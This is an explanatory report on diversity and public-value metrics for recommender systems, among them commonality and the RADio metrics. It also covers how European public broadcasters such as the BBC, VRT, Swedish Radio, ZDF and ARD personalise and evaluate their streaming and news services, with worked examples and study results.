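System A shows its first user both films, in first and third place. She has seen half the category after the first place, half after the second, and all of it after the third. Her familiarity is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.125 × 1) = 0.5. The second user sees only one of the films, in third place, so his familiarity is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. System B shows each user one of the films in second place, so each has a familiarity of (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.125 × 0.5) = 0.1875.

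| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First user's familiarity | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Second user's familiarity | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Average | 0.281 | 0.1875 |
| Commonality (product) | 0.0313 | 0.0352 |

A developer who took the average would choose System A, which shows films from the category three times in all, while one who used commonality would choose System B, which shows them twice. Multiplication favours equality, because two numbers with a fixed total have their largest product when they are equal.

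Commonality also differs from most fairness metrics, which measure how much of a list a category fills, because it uses recall. If all ten films on a list are by women, women fill 100% of the places. But if the catalogue has 1,000 films by women, the list covers only 1% of them, so familiarity is low.

Large categories therefore score much lower than small ones, which makes their scores hard to combine. In their first paper, Ferraro and colleagues averaged the commonality of all categories and found that a single category could dominate the result. In the longer paper, they ranked the systems separately for each category and added up the ranks, with the lowest total winning. This method, known as a Borda count, is more stable but counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Adding more systems to the comparison can also change which of two existing systems ranks higher.

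### Tests on films, music and books

Ferraro and colleagues tested the metric on three public datasets. The film data, from the website MovieLens, contained about a million ratings of roughly 3,900 films by 6,040 people. The music data, from Last.fm, covered 18,711 listeners and 28,341 items after the researchers removed those with little activity. The book data, from LibraryThing, covered 7,279 readers and 37,232 books.

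The researchers acted as the editors and chose categories that recommender systems tend to neglect. The film categories included female directors, independent films, films not in English and eleven regions from Central America to East Asia. The music categories were female and non-binary artists and eight regions. The nine book categories included Africa, Latin America, LGBT subjects and the environment. The researchers did not consult a value community, so the tests show how the formula behaves but not how the proposed institution would work.

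They then ranked recommender systems by commonality and by existing metrics, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (tau). This takes every pair of systems and calculates:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means that two metrics rank the systems identically, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| Existing metric | Films | Music | Books |
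|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (accuracy) | −0.12 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| NDCG (accuracy, with more weight on top places) | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Disparate exposure (fairness between categories) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal exposure (fairness) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Squared difference from equal exposure (fairness) | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.65 |
| Intra-list distance (variety of genres within a list) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
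| Profile distance (difference from genres the user already likes) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Ferraro and colleagues say in their introduction that commonality does not correlate with existing metrics. This is fair for accuracy and most of the fairness metrics, whose results vary widely between collections, but not for intra-list distance. A τ of 0.73 means the two metrics put about 87% of pairs in the same order, and 0.85 means about 93%. The agreement is surprising because the researchers calculated intra-list distance from genres, without using the editorial categories. It also stayed high when they shrank the largest category or made all categories the same size.

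A developer choosing among existing systems could therefore use intra-list distance, which has existed for years, and would usually make the same choice. Multiplying scores across users is not entirely new either. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the Kullback–Leibler fairness metric contains a similar product, although it multiplies shares of a list instead of recall.

The best defence of commonality is that metrics that give similar results for existing systems can still give different results for new ones. An engineer maximising intra-list distance could fill every list with American films from ten different genres. Those lists would score well for variety, but their commonality for Senegalese film would be zero. Comparing systems built to maximise each metric would be a better test of whether commonality adds anything, but Ferraro and colleagues did not do this.

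They also checked whether the metric would still work with poor data, such as missing gender labels for some directors. Removing labels at random lowered the scores but barely changed the order of the systems, because all the scores fell about equally. Real gaps are unlikely to be random, though. A database may well have fuller records for French directors than for Senegalese ones.

### The cost in accuracy

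The first paper, which covered only films, found a clear conflict between commonality and accuracy. The most accurate of the twenty systems that Ferraro and colleagues compared had very low commonality, while a system that ranked films at random had much higher commonality. The correlation between commonality and NDCG was −0.45. In the longer paper, the correlation is only −0.21 for films and is positive for music. Both papers use the same film ratings and take their rankings from the same earlier study, so much of the change probably comes from the new way of combining categories. Whether existing systems show a trade-off between commonality and accuracy depends a good deal on such details.

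Developers can add promoted items to a personalised list instead of relying on existing systems. Ferraro and colleagues tried this with films. For each place in the list, they took the next film from the user's personalised list with probability p, and otherwise took one from a promoted list that rotated through the categories. If p is 0.8, a list of twenty films will contain about four promoted ones.

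As Ferraro and colleagues promoted more films, commonality rose and accuracy fell gradually. Systems that started out more accurate mostly stayed more accurate than the others at each level of commonality. The researchers report this trade-off only for films and call the method a proof of concept.

The measured loss of accuracy may overstate how much users would mind. The test counts a recommendation as correct if the user had rated the film highly, and as a mistake if she had not rated it. A Senegalese film she has never heard of therefore counts as a mistake, even if she would have loved it. But because the test uses old ratings, it also cannot detect whether users would get annoyed and cancel their subscriptions.

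### Where the metric goes wrong

Commonality is the product of every user's familiarity with a category, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose a service has 1,000 users. System C gives 999 of them a familiarity of 0.5 and the other a familiarity of zero, while System D gives everyone 0.01. System C scores zero, and System D's score is tiny but positive. System D therefore ranks higher, even though almost everyone would know the category far better under System C.

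Ferraro and colleagues call their approach very conservative and defend it as a way to stop developers from neglecting a minority of users. That justifies penalising inequality, but not letting one person decide the result. A list that ranks the entire catalogue never produces a zero, because every film appears somewhere, but real home pages are short and can leave out a whole category. If viewers can hide what they don't want, as the football fan could hide the news bulletin, one viewer who hides a category could reduce its score to zero, however familiar everyone else is with it. A service that respected such choices would have to leave those viewers out of the calculation or report a measure less sensitive to one person, such as the share of users above a minimum level of familiarity.

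The metric also treats every user as a beginner who sees only one list, so a viewer who has watched a hundred Korean films counts the same as one who has watched none. It counts an item as familiar once the user has reached it on the list, even if she scrolls past the same film every night for a month without watching it.

Commonality also does not require users to see the same things, because recall counts how many items from a category a user reaches, not which ones. In the worked example, System B would score 0.0352 whether both users got the same film or each got a different one. This may help explain why random lists scored well, since they usually differ from one user to the next. The method for adding promoted films also picks them according to each user's predicted taste, so a thriller fan might get a Korean thriller and her neighbour a Korean romance. Both would learn something about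 Korean film, but they couldn't discuss it the way people discuss a programme they all watched the night before.

Even when a service recommends the same film to two neighbours, they cannot tell, because each sees a list that looks personal. Broadcast viewers knew that others were watching too, and that knowledge was part of the shared experience that universality was supposed to provide. A service could restore some of it by labelling a film as this week's choice for everybody, but the label would not change the commonality score.

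Commonality measures how widely a service distributes chosen material, but nobody has yet shown that a higher score strengthens cultural citizenship. Companies can check an accuracy metric against what people later watch or whether they renew their subscriptions. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that commonality can't be validated against a later outcome like these, which is why they rely heavily on theory. A service could test the link by promoting the chosen films to a random half of its users for a year, then asking both halves what they know and feel about the people those films portray.

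### Which democracy should a news recommender serve?

Media scholars use the term exposure diversity for the variety that people actually encounter, as opposed to the variety available to them. Recommender systems affect this kind of diversity most directly. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, argues that deciding how much of it is desirable requires first choosing a theory of democracy. She describes three theories in detail and a fourth more briefly.

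The council's plan to demolish a housing estate shows how they differ.

| Theory | Who should see the story | Which views they should see | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | People who are interested in it, and others if it becomes an election issue | Whatever they choose, with popular views more prominent | Up to the user |
| Participatory | Everyone the decision affects, in a form that suits them | All the main views, in proportion to their support | Engaging, and emotional if that helps people take part |
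| Deliberative | Everyone, so that they can discuss it | Each side equally, especially views that are new to the reader | Calm and balanced |
| Critical | Everyone, including people who would rather not | Mostly those of tenants and others who seldom get a hearing | Provocative |

On the liberal theory, citizens need to know enough to vote and can otherwise read what they like. Helberger says that a diet of cat videos and celebrity news could be fine if people have freely chosen it. Filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their interests, could even be useful, because a housing expert who reads about little else may be able to warn the public about a bad plan. A recommender built on this theory still has to protect privacy and let users change its settings, because otherwise users' choices are not really their own.

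Filter bubbles conflict most with the deliberative theory, but Helberger thinks personalisation could also serve this theory best. A system can recommend the tenants' best argument to a reader who supports the demolition, and the council's best argument to a tenant. They would read different articles, chosen to help them understand each other. This complicates the case against personalisation, since personal recommendations don't have to repeat what someone already likes.

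Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender. Commonality is closest to a mixture of the participatory and critical theories, because it is meant to foster a shared culture and promote neglected voices. A supporter of the liberal theory could reject it for the same reason Peacock rejected guardians of the public interest. Ferraro and colleagues argue for their principles at length, but only people who already accept those principles will value a high commonality score.

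The list of theories is also open to dispute. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) objects that research on news recommenders draws mostly on liberal and deliberative ideas and often ignores agonism, the view that political conflict is a permanent and healthy part of democracy. Agonists might want a recommender to make the dispute between tenants and developers clearer instead of steering both sides towards agreement.

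### The RADio metrics

A group based mainly in Amsterdam has turned Helberger's theories into numbers. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five metrics:

- Calibration compares a user's recommendations with what she has read before.
- Fragmentation compares the stories that different users get.
- Activation compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available ones are.
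- Representation does the same for political viewpoints.
- Alternative Voices does the same for members of minority groups.

The original versions used different scales and mostly ignored the order of a list. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, put all five on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave more weight to items near the top. Each metric compares two distributions, P and Q, such as the shares of different stories in two users' lists. An item in place i has a weight of 1/i. The distance between the distributions is then:

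D = √[H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)]

M is the average of P and Q. H is entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the shares p in a distribution. It is higher when the distribution is more evenly spread.

Suppose one reader gets the demolition story first and a football story second, and another gets them in the opposite order. The first story has a weight of 1 and the second ½, so each reader's top story has two-thirds of the total and the other has one-third. Fragmentation between the two readers is 0.29. It would be 0 if they got the stories in the same order and about 1 if they had no stories in common.

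In a longer version of the paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tested these metrics on the records of a million MSN News users from autumn 2019. They compared four neural recommender systems with a random ranking and one that put the most-clicked articles first. The neural systems matched readers' past interests better than the two simple rankings. But their Fragmentation scores were all between 0.88 and 0.90, close to the most-clicked ranking's 0.89.

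That last result is odd, because a list of popular articles should be much the same for everyone. The likely explanation is that each system could only reorder articles that MSN had already shown to that user, so most of the selection happened before the test began. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies the RADio metrics to this earlier stage, when a system picks a few candidates from a large supply of articles. It drops the weighting by rank because it measures how varied the candidates are, whatever their order.

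### What a divergence can and cannot tell an editor

A RADio score measures how far apart two distributions are but not which way they differ. If half the people named in the available articles belong to minorities, a list that named only members of minorities and a list that named none would both score 0.56 on Alternative Voices. An editor who followed the critical theory and asked for a high score could therefore get the list that named none. Random lists had the highest divergence on all five metrics in the MSN test, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues rightly refuse to conclude that random selection suits the critical theory.

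Editors can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance what mix they want. *D-RDW* (2025), which proposes a new way to generate news recommendations, sets a target value for each metric and uses these targets to rank systems. The new method's recommendations were among the closest to readers' usual topics, and their mix of political parties was among the furthest from the mix in the available news. Whether the second result is good depends on which parties gained.

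The metrics also depend on the quality of the article labels. Vrijenhoek and colleagues labelled a person as a minority voice if the software recognised a name but could not find a matching Wikipedia page. By this rule, a local plumber would count as a minority voice whatever his background, and a famous black politician would not. They admit that the method is greatly oversimplified. The scores also depend on how narrowly topics are defined. For the same recommendations, the average Calibration score rose from about 0.6 to 0.8 when they sorted articles into narrow topics such as baseball instead of broad ones such as sport.

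*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) labels viewpoints by frame, the angle from which an article presents an issue. One report might treat the demolition as a question of cost and another as a question of fairness to tenants. Frames can distinguish these articles even if both mention the same politicians, which the original method for Representation could not do. But they don't show whether a reader has understood the other side's argument.

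The metrics became easier to use with *RADio-* (2024), a simplified and more clearly documented version of the original software. According to its notes, the original's complicated data preparation made it slow and difficult to reuse.

### Commonality and Fragmentation compared

Fragmentation is the closest RADio metric to commonality, but the two measure different things. If every reader gets the same three stories about a royal wedding, Fragmentation is zero, the best possible score for someone who wants a shared public sphere. If those stories fall outside an editor's chosen categories, commonality for those categories is also zero, but that is the worst possible score. If half the viewers of a film service get one Senegalese film and the other half get another, in the same place on otherwise identical lists, commonality for Senegalese film would be the same as if everyone had got the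 same film, but a version of Fragmentation for films would be higher.

Neglected users also affect the two metrics differently. Fragmentation is an average over randomly chosen pairs of users, so a few isolated people hardly change it, but a single isolated person can make commonality collapse. A service that wanted its users to share a varied culture could calculate both, and look separately at the users with the lowest familiarity. If its editors only wanted everyone to see one particular film, they could count how many people had watched it instead.

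## How public broadcasters use recommender systems

Public broadcasters started personalising their streaming services several years before researchers proposed commonality or the RADio metrics. In 2018 Van den Bulck and Moe compared how VRT in Flanders (Dutch-speaking Belgium) and NRK in Norway reconciled personal recommendations with universality. Broadcasters have since had to address this in their software, and they do so in different ways. VRT scores how varied each viewer's habits are, Swedish Radio has editors score every news story, and the BBC asks editors to test a recommender system before the public sees it. All three still use audience figures to judge success.

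Public broadcasters personalise in large part because of competition. For *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 11 BBC staff and representatives of six other European public broadcasters. These organisations had been losing audiences to private companies for decades and felt they needed recommender systems to keep up. Nearly all the interviewees thought that audiences wanted and expected personalisation, but the institute, which did the research in partnership with the BBC, found little public evidence for this. It advised broadcasters not to adopt the systems widely until they had such evidence, because otherwise they might simply be copying their commercial rivals.

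### How the BBC approves a recommender

The BBC's recommendations team doubts that any existing set of metrics captures the corporation's public purposes, so it requires each new system to pass a review by editors (Piscopo, McGovern and colleagues, *Recommenders with values*, 2024). A commercial service, by contrast, can train its software to maximise a measure such as clicks.

Data scientists first compare several methods on past data, measuring accuracy and how much of the catalogue each method recommends. They choose one with editors and product managers, who must decide, for instance, whether better accuracy is worth a narrower selection. Editors then collect items likely to cause trouble, such as programmes on political, legal or distressing subjects, and the team feeds them into a prototype. The editors score and comment on the resulting recommendations, the data scientists adjust the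 software, and they repeat this until the scores reach a set threshold. The system goes live only if it then stays above a quality threshold for a certain number of consecutive weeks.

Many of the adjustments that public broadcasters make to recommendations are "business rules", which filter or reorder the list after the software has ranked it. For *Public service algorithms* (2025), Iordache, Martin and Johnson interviewed eight people at the BBC and eight at VRT in 2024. A BBC editor told them that programmes about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders stay in the catalogue but are recommended only when highly relevant. Other rules block old items or promote programmes the BBC wants people to see, which may be unusual or popular.

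This process is better at preventing bad recommendations than at choosing between acceptable ones. Once a system is live, the BBC by default judges its success by click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click. Suppose two systems both pass the editors' test. One gets 40 clicks per 1,000 recommendations, and the other gets 37 but introduces many more viewers to programmes from countries they know little about. The first system scores higher on click-through rate, which doesn't measure how many viewers are introduced to such programmes. Piscopo and colleagues call this approach naive and say the BBC is working on better measures.

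Editors also directly control much of the homepage. On iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, only a few rows, such as "Recommended for you", are fully automatic. In "New and Trending", editors choose the programmes and software orders them for each viewer. Editors fill much of the rest of the homepage themselves, so they can show everyone a Senegalese film even if the software would recommend it to very few people.

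### Growth before breadth

The BBC's chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that a public service algorithm involves a "trade-off between growth and breadth". In the officer's view, growth comes first, so the software should find out what people like and help them get it, so that they see some value in the BBC. After that, it can show them that the BBC offers more than they thought.

There is a reasonable public service argument for this order. A person who never opens iPlayer will not discover anything on it, and universality requires the BBC to reach her. She also pays the same licence fee as everyone else. Knowing when to move on to breadth is difficult. If the BBC waits until someone watches every week, less frequent viewers will keep getting more of what they already like, even though they may know least about the rest of the catalogue.

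The BBC promises in its strategy that its algorithms will introduce people to different kinds of content. British regulation does not specifically require the BBC to use its algorithms to broaden people's tastes, so a manager who put growth first would not be breaking a rule.

### VRT's taste score

VRT's 2021 to 2025 contract with the Flemish government required it to develop a recommender system that broadens people's tastes and to keep assessing whether the system works. When VRT relaunched its streaming service as VRT MAX in 2022, it needed a way to measure those tastes.

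The result was a score from 0 to 100 based on six categories of programme, mostly genres, chosen by VRT's editors. A viewer who watches only fiction scores 0, and one who divides her viewing evenly among all six categories scores 100. One formula that fits this description is the entropy of her viewing divided by the highest entropy possible with six categories. Under that formula, someone who watched only fiction and news, in equal amounts, would score 39.

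VRT uses two kinds of recommendation algorithm. One recommends what similar viewers have watched, to bring people back more often. The other is meant to raise the taste score by recommending categories that are new to each viewer but not too far from their preferences. Between September and December 2022, the average score doubled among people who had low scores when VRT MAX launched. The Flemish media regulator considered this a clear result, though it noted that editors' choices had also helped.

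The doubling is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people whose scores are unusually low at one moment tend to score higher later even if nothing changes. VRT also found that scores vary over the year. A fair test would compare viewers who got the taste-broadening recommendations with similar viewers who did not.

The score can also rise even if a viewer discovers nothing new. Suppose she watches eight hours of fiction and one hour of news in a month, which gives her a score of 19 on the entropy formula. If she watches one hour of each the next month, her score rises to 39, although she has watched seven hours less. VRT would need to look at how much she watches as well as how she divides her viewing.

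Some of VRT's data analysts see the duty to broaden people's tastes as an obstacle to an effective recommender. A market researcher there said that the work "would be much easier if we were a commercial organisation", because then VRT could give people more of the same. In a follow-up interview, the manager of VRT MAX said that the data team seldom talked about broadening tastes now that the algorithm was running and they had other priorities.

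One of VRT's directors wants to go further and weight programmes by public value. A documentary about how a sports club holds a neighbourhood together currently counts the same as a football match. Under the proposal, the documentary would count for more, and VRT's staff would decide how much.

### Swedish Radio's scores for news

Swedish Radio uses a system that ranks news stories by how editors rate them, rather than by predicting what each listener wants. Zachrison (2020), then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, explains how it works in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*.

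A reporter files a story as an audio clip, usually one or two minutes long. Before publication, the duty editor answers questions about three things:

- **Size.** The story may be extraordinary, large, standard or light. An extraordinary story dominates the day, while a light one adds variety.
- **Public service value.** The editor considers whether the story covers a neglected place or community, includes the people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotion, uses sound well, or grew out of contact with listeners.
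- **Lifespan.** Traffic news has a short life, an investigation has a long one, and most stories are standard.

The software turns these answers into points and places the story in a playlist or on a website. The points start to fall as soon as the story is out. In Zachrison's example, a significant story might start with 25 points and lead the page, but a couple of hours later a fresh story of average value would overtake it.

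Suppose the council's plan to demolish a housing estate gets 25 points at nine in the morning and loses three an hour. By noon it has 16, and a new story with 18 points takes its place. If the editor had given it a long life, so that it lost only one point an hour, it would still have 22 points and would stay at the top. The editor's judgement about lifespan can therefore matter as much as the judgement about importance. (The hourly losses are invented, since Zachrison does not give the real ones.)

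Swedish Radio had its local newsrooms score stories, partly so that editors in Stockholm would not decide what mattered everywhere else. In September 2020, its 26 local stations began using software to order their news. Until then, an editor had reordered stories by hand all day. The broadcaster had about 40 playlists to maintain, including ones in Arabic, Finnish and Farsi.

In this first version, everyone who opened the same playlist heard it in the same order, so the software did not divide the audience. Zachrison hoped to add personal playlists later, based on where listeners lived and eventually on what they had heard before. He wanted these to still include the day's most important news and some surprises.

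Swedish Radio's scoring criteria are open to argument. Giving points for strong emotion could place a story about a tearful tenant above a dry but more useful report on the council's budget. Commercial feeds often favour emotional stories too, because people click on them. Swedish Radio's system at least makes the preference explicit, so its journalists can object to it.

### How the scores changed reporting

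Journalists changed their behaviour, though not always as planned. At first, local desks rated most stories "standard", so the software could barely distinguish between them. Zachrison also reported that the system encouraged reporters to leave the office more often, because a story from the scene scored higher than one put together over the phone.

He was describing his own project, but later research supports him on this point. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) draws on an ethnography, a long period of close observation, at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023. After the system's launch, reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more creatively to convey a sense of place. The paper attributes the main effects inside the organisation to the scoring categories, from which journalists learned what kind of work their managers valued, rather than to the automatic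 sorting.

The scores also let managers check on journalists. The ethnography describes continuous auditing, and *Managing Public Service*, an earlier study of the same project, found that managers used it to collect data on several kinds of internal work. This monitoring can help a broadcaster notice that it never reports from a particular town, but it can also lead a reporter to visit a housing estate to raise her score when she would have learned more from the council's accounts.

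Zachrison later became Swedish Radio's head of AI. The Fix's interview with him, *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024), describes audience growth as the goal behind every use of AI there. A broadcaster can therefore order a news playlist by public service values while its wider AI strategy aims for a bigger audience.

### ZDF's four public value metrics

The German public broadcaster ZDF aimed to automate and personalise most of its streaming service while still meeting its public duties. *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023) reports that by September 2023, recommendation software accounted for half of the viewing that began on the service's start page. About 60% of people who used the service on a smart television clicked on personalised recommendations.

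ZDF calculates four metrics for its recommender system alongside clicks and viewing time. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommends. Novelty measures how often it recommends things few people watch, and diversity measures how varied the recommendations are. Serendipity measures how often they fall outside a person's known interests. A Senegalese film recommended to a football fan would count towards both novelty and serendipity. The same film would count only towards novelty if it were recommended to someone who watches West African films every week.

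Grün says there is no single public service algorithm, so ZDF weights the metrics differently in different parts of the page. In the large banner at the top, it wants new users to see a varied selection and regular users to see something unexpected. The banner uses a bandit algorithm, which mostly shows programmes that have done well with similar users but sometimes tries others to find out whether people like them. In early results, the automated positions showed about 150 different programmes a day.

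Across the whole service, people watched about 20% of the catalogue each day through automatic recommendations, so this viewing extended well beyond a few popular programmes. But this measure, called coverage, combines what all viewers see, so unlike commonality it doesn't measure whether a category of programme reached every viewer.

ZDF also found that adding some randomness, or forcing different programmes into a list, improved its business measures. If this finding is right, the trade-off between growth and breadth that worries managers at the BBC and VRT may be smaller than they think, at least for modest amounts of variety.

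### A live test at ARD

The best public evidence on how public broadcasters use recommender systems comes from ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week test of five kinds of recommendation list on 109,318 registered users, starting in April 2025. Three kinds were personalised, and each went to 30% of users. Another 5% of users got random selections from highlights that editors had picked, and the last 5% got random programmes.

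The simplest personalised method, item-based nearest neighbours, recommends programmes with audiences similar to those of programmes the user has already watched. Matrix factorisation represents users and programmes as sets of numbers and uses these to match users with programmes. The third method is a neural network.

| | Recommendations clicked | Average share of a video watched | Share of available programmes recommended | Recommendations from the most popular 2% | Diversity score |
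|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 44.5% | 0.71 |
| Editors' highlights | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 98.0% | 0.64 |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 84.2% | 0.60 |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 0.62 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 0.59 |

People clicked on personalised recommendations about three times as often as on the editors' highlights, and they watched more of each video they started. This is some of the evidence the Ada Lovelace Institute had found missing. But the clicks show only that people preferred one list to the other, which doesn't establish that they want ARD to track their viewing.

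Of ARD's three personalised methods, the one whose recommendations people watched most also recommended the widest range of programmes and relied least on popular ones. Its diversity score was slightly lower than those of the other two. ARD therefore did not have to lose viewing to recommend a wider range of programmes, although it might if it increased diversity much further.

The comparison is unfair to editors in one respect, because the highlights stayed the same for the two weeks, whereas editors normally update their pages and the software retrained every other day. The random list was also drawn from programmes that were already fairly popular.

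Hauck and colleagues compared the three personalised methods on past data before the live test, and the neural network performed best. With real users, the nearest-neighbour method did better on viewing time, and it trained in 14 minutes rather than nearly four hours. Ferraro and colleagues used only past data to compare systems for commonality, so their rankings might also change in live use.

### What editors and software promote

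*Let Me Entertain You* (de Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues, 2025) used 2022 data from one of Germany's largest public streaming platforms to compare what was available with what editors and personalised software recommended, and with what people clicked. Editors and software both promoted much more entertainment than its share of the catalogue, although public broadcasters often trust editors to protect their mission and see software as the risk.

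| | Education | Information | Culture | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos available | 24% | 42% | 16% | 18% |
| Hours of video available | 27% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Editors' recommendations | 16% | 6% | 8% | 69% |
| Software's recommendations | 43% | 3% | 6% | 47% |
| Clicks on editors' recommendations | 11% | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| Clicks on software's recommendations | 38% | Under 1% | 8% | 54% |
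| Clicks after a search | 9% | 6% | 18% | 66% |

The software recommended far more education than the editors did, and neither recommended much information or culture. The low figure for information is partly sensible, because the catalogue includes many short news videos that soon go out of date. The low figure for culture is harder to explain, because culture received 18% of clicks after a search but made up only 8% of the editors' recommendations and 6% of the software's. Some people who wanted culture therefore had to search for it.

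The study concludes that recommendations influence viewing more than users' own preferences do, because people mostly clicked on the kinds of video they were shown. But the software had learned from what people watched, and the editors were presumably guessing what people would like. Even when viewers searched for themselves, two-thirds of their clicks went to entertainment. The figures therefore fit equally well whether recommendations shape taste or follow it.

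The study has other limitations. The researchers had no record of the editors' choices, so they recovered them from an internet archive for 11 of the 15 days. They also put each video in a single category, although a satirical programme can both inform and entertain. Even so, de Zoeten and colleagues make a good case for checking editors' choices with the same metrics that broadcasters apply to software. They also suggest that the platform test more algorithmic recommendations.

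### Where viewing time still decides

Recommender systems can only promote the programmes available, which broadcasters also judge by audience figures. ZDF has tried to judge its programmes more broadly with a management tool called the ZDF-Compass. It developed the tool largely because German law requires public broadcasters to report every two years on the quantity and quality of what they offer.

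Riemann (2025), in *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?*, studied the Compass through seven interviews and internal and public documents. The tool has four levels. The first two are use and quality. The third is whether programmes inform, educate, entertain, advise or convey culture, and the fourth is whether people think ZDF is worth its share of the broadcasting fee, €4.69 a month.

ZDF measures most of the upper levels by asking its audience. For example, to find out whether a programme informs people, it asks viewers whether they agree that the programme helps them understand the world better. This avoids the old assumption that anything a public broadcaster makes must be good. But viewers cannot always tell whether a documentary is accurate, so a persuasive but misleading one might score very well. ARD relies more on analysing the programmes themselves.

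ZDF has set priorities only for the first level, where viewing time and reach count most. It has not settled how to weigh these against trust, diversity or any other public value when they conflict. Suppose one programme gains 10% more viewing time but loses some of its viewers' trust, while another does the opposite. The Compass would record both changes but not show which programme had done better, and a manager under pressure would probably go by viewing time, which is reported every morning.

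The problem was clearer in a trial version for individual programmes. ZDF asked each production team to choose a main purpose, such as informing or entertaining, and to agree on targets in advance so that nobody could pick a flattering number afterwards. But the trial left out the quality level, partly because there was not enough data. Since ZDF counts public debate as part of quality, the trial would not have recorded a national debate started by a political programme.

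### Labels, logins and staff

Poor labelling of the catalogue is often the first practical obstacle. Software cannot promote films from West Africa if the catalogue does not record where films come from. Staff interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute consistently complained of poor or inconsistent labels, especially when they tried to recommend a varied selection rather than optimise only for clicks. De Zoeten and colleagues had to leave out children's programmes partly because the labels did not describe their content. The Institute recommended that each broadcaster put one central team in charge of labelling.

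Broadcasters also need to know who is watching. Since 2017 the BBC and VRT have required people to sign in to watch programmes on demand. The BBC argued that without a login it could neither personalise iPlayer nor measure whether it was reaching everyone. But a compulsory login may put some people off, and ZDF decided in 2019 not to require one. The BBC's recommender systems used only people's past activity, and left out gender and other personal characteristics for fear of adding to existing biases.

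The hardest obstacles are probably inside the organisations. One BBC director said the corporation still thinks like a broadcaster, with technology built around scheduling eighteen versions of BBC One. Many of its technologists come from outside public service broadcasting and depend on editors to explain its rules, but some feel the editors slow them down. At VRT, television channels and radio stations compete for a few places on the landing page. About ten people curated VRT MAX, and their manager had asked for twice as many. A channel manager there was unsure which figure was meant to measure success.

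Public broadcasters have been slow to explain their recommender systems to audiences. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most said they were committed to transparency but communicated little. It suggested letting people choose between algorithms and involving the public in designing them. ZDF has gone further than most by running a website that describes its algorithms, metrics and known weaknesses. Piscopo and colleagues at the BBC admitted that they still had no way to show users how the broadcaster arrived at its recommendations.

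Sharing the work would especially help smaller broadcasters. ARD has published data from its streaming service for researchers, and ZDF planned to release some of its software. The two are also working with the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio on a project called Streaming OS. D64 (2026), a German group that campaigns on digital policy, welcomed the project and its planned partnerships with scientific, cultural and educational institutions.

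### Scoring news with a language model

Several European public newsrooms now use AI for the kind of judgement that Swedish Radio gave to its duty editors. Their joint project, the Public Service Algorithm, runs every article in a shared news hub through a large language model. According to a guide from Yepnews, the model is used to assess qualities such as relevance across borders, attention to solutions, seldom-heard voices and depth of analysis. Editors use the results to find stories worth promoting.

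A model can rate thousands of articles, and it would not mark most of them "standard" to save time unless its instructions led it to. But it has only the text, whereas a local editor in Sweden knows which villages her station has ignored for years. The model may therefore treat any unfamiliar name as a neglected voice, much as the RADio researchers' software did. The newsrooms could check for this error by having editors score a sample of articles without seeing the model's ratings, then reviewing the stories on which the editors and the model disagree.

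## Whether public media and public-minded ranking benefit citizens

Most public good arguments assume that people benefit, for example by becoming better informed, more tolerant or more likely to vote. Broadcasters' click counts and researchers' calculations of how widely a service spreads chosen material don't measure these benefits. Comparisons of audiences and countries suggest that public media bring large benefits, but it is hard to tell what caused the differences. Experiments that change people's feeds give firmer evidence of cause, and so far they have found small effects on hostility between political parties. The largest experiment found no effect on knowledge of the news.

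### What viewers of public news know

*Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) used online surveys from 2010 to compare viewers of public and commercial television news in six countries. About 750 to 1,200 people in each country answered 10 to 16 questions, such as what office Angela Merkel held and why Tiger Woods had stopped playing golf. The study compared people who watched a channel's news at least five days a week with people who watched it less often, matching the two groups on age, education, interest in the news, and use of newspapers and radio.

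The table gives the difference in knowledge between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. A gain of 0.47 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 68th.

| Country | Regular viewers of public television news | Regular viewers of commercial television news |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | +0.47 | +0.12 |
| Japan | +0.46 | +0.24 |
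| United Kingdom | +0.31 | −0.30 |
| Canada | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| South Korea | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Italy | −0.11 | +0.14 |

The gains for public television in the first four countries are too large to be due to chance, but the South Korean and Italian figures could be. Public news had the clearest advantage where the broadcaster was mostly publicly funded, had a large audience and had strong legal independence. Italy's broadcaster was the least independent of the six. Soroka and colleagues admit that six countries are too few to confirm this pattern statistically.

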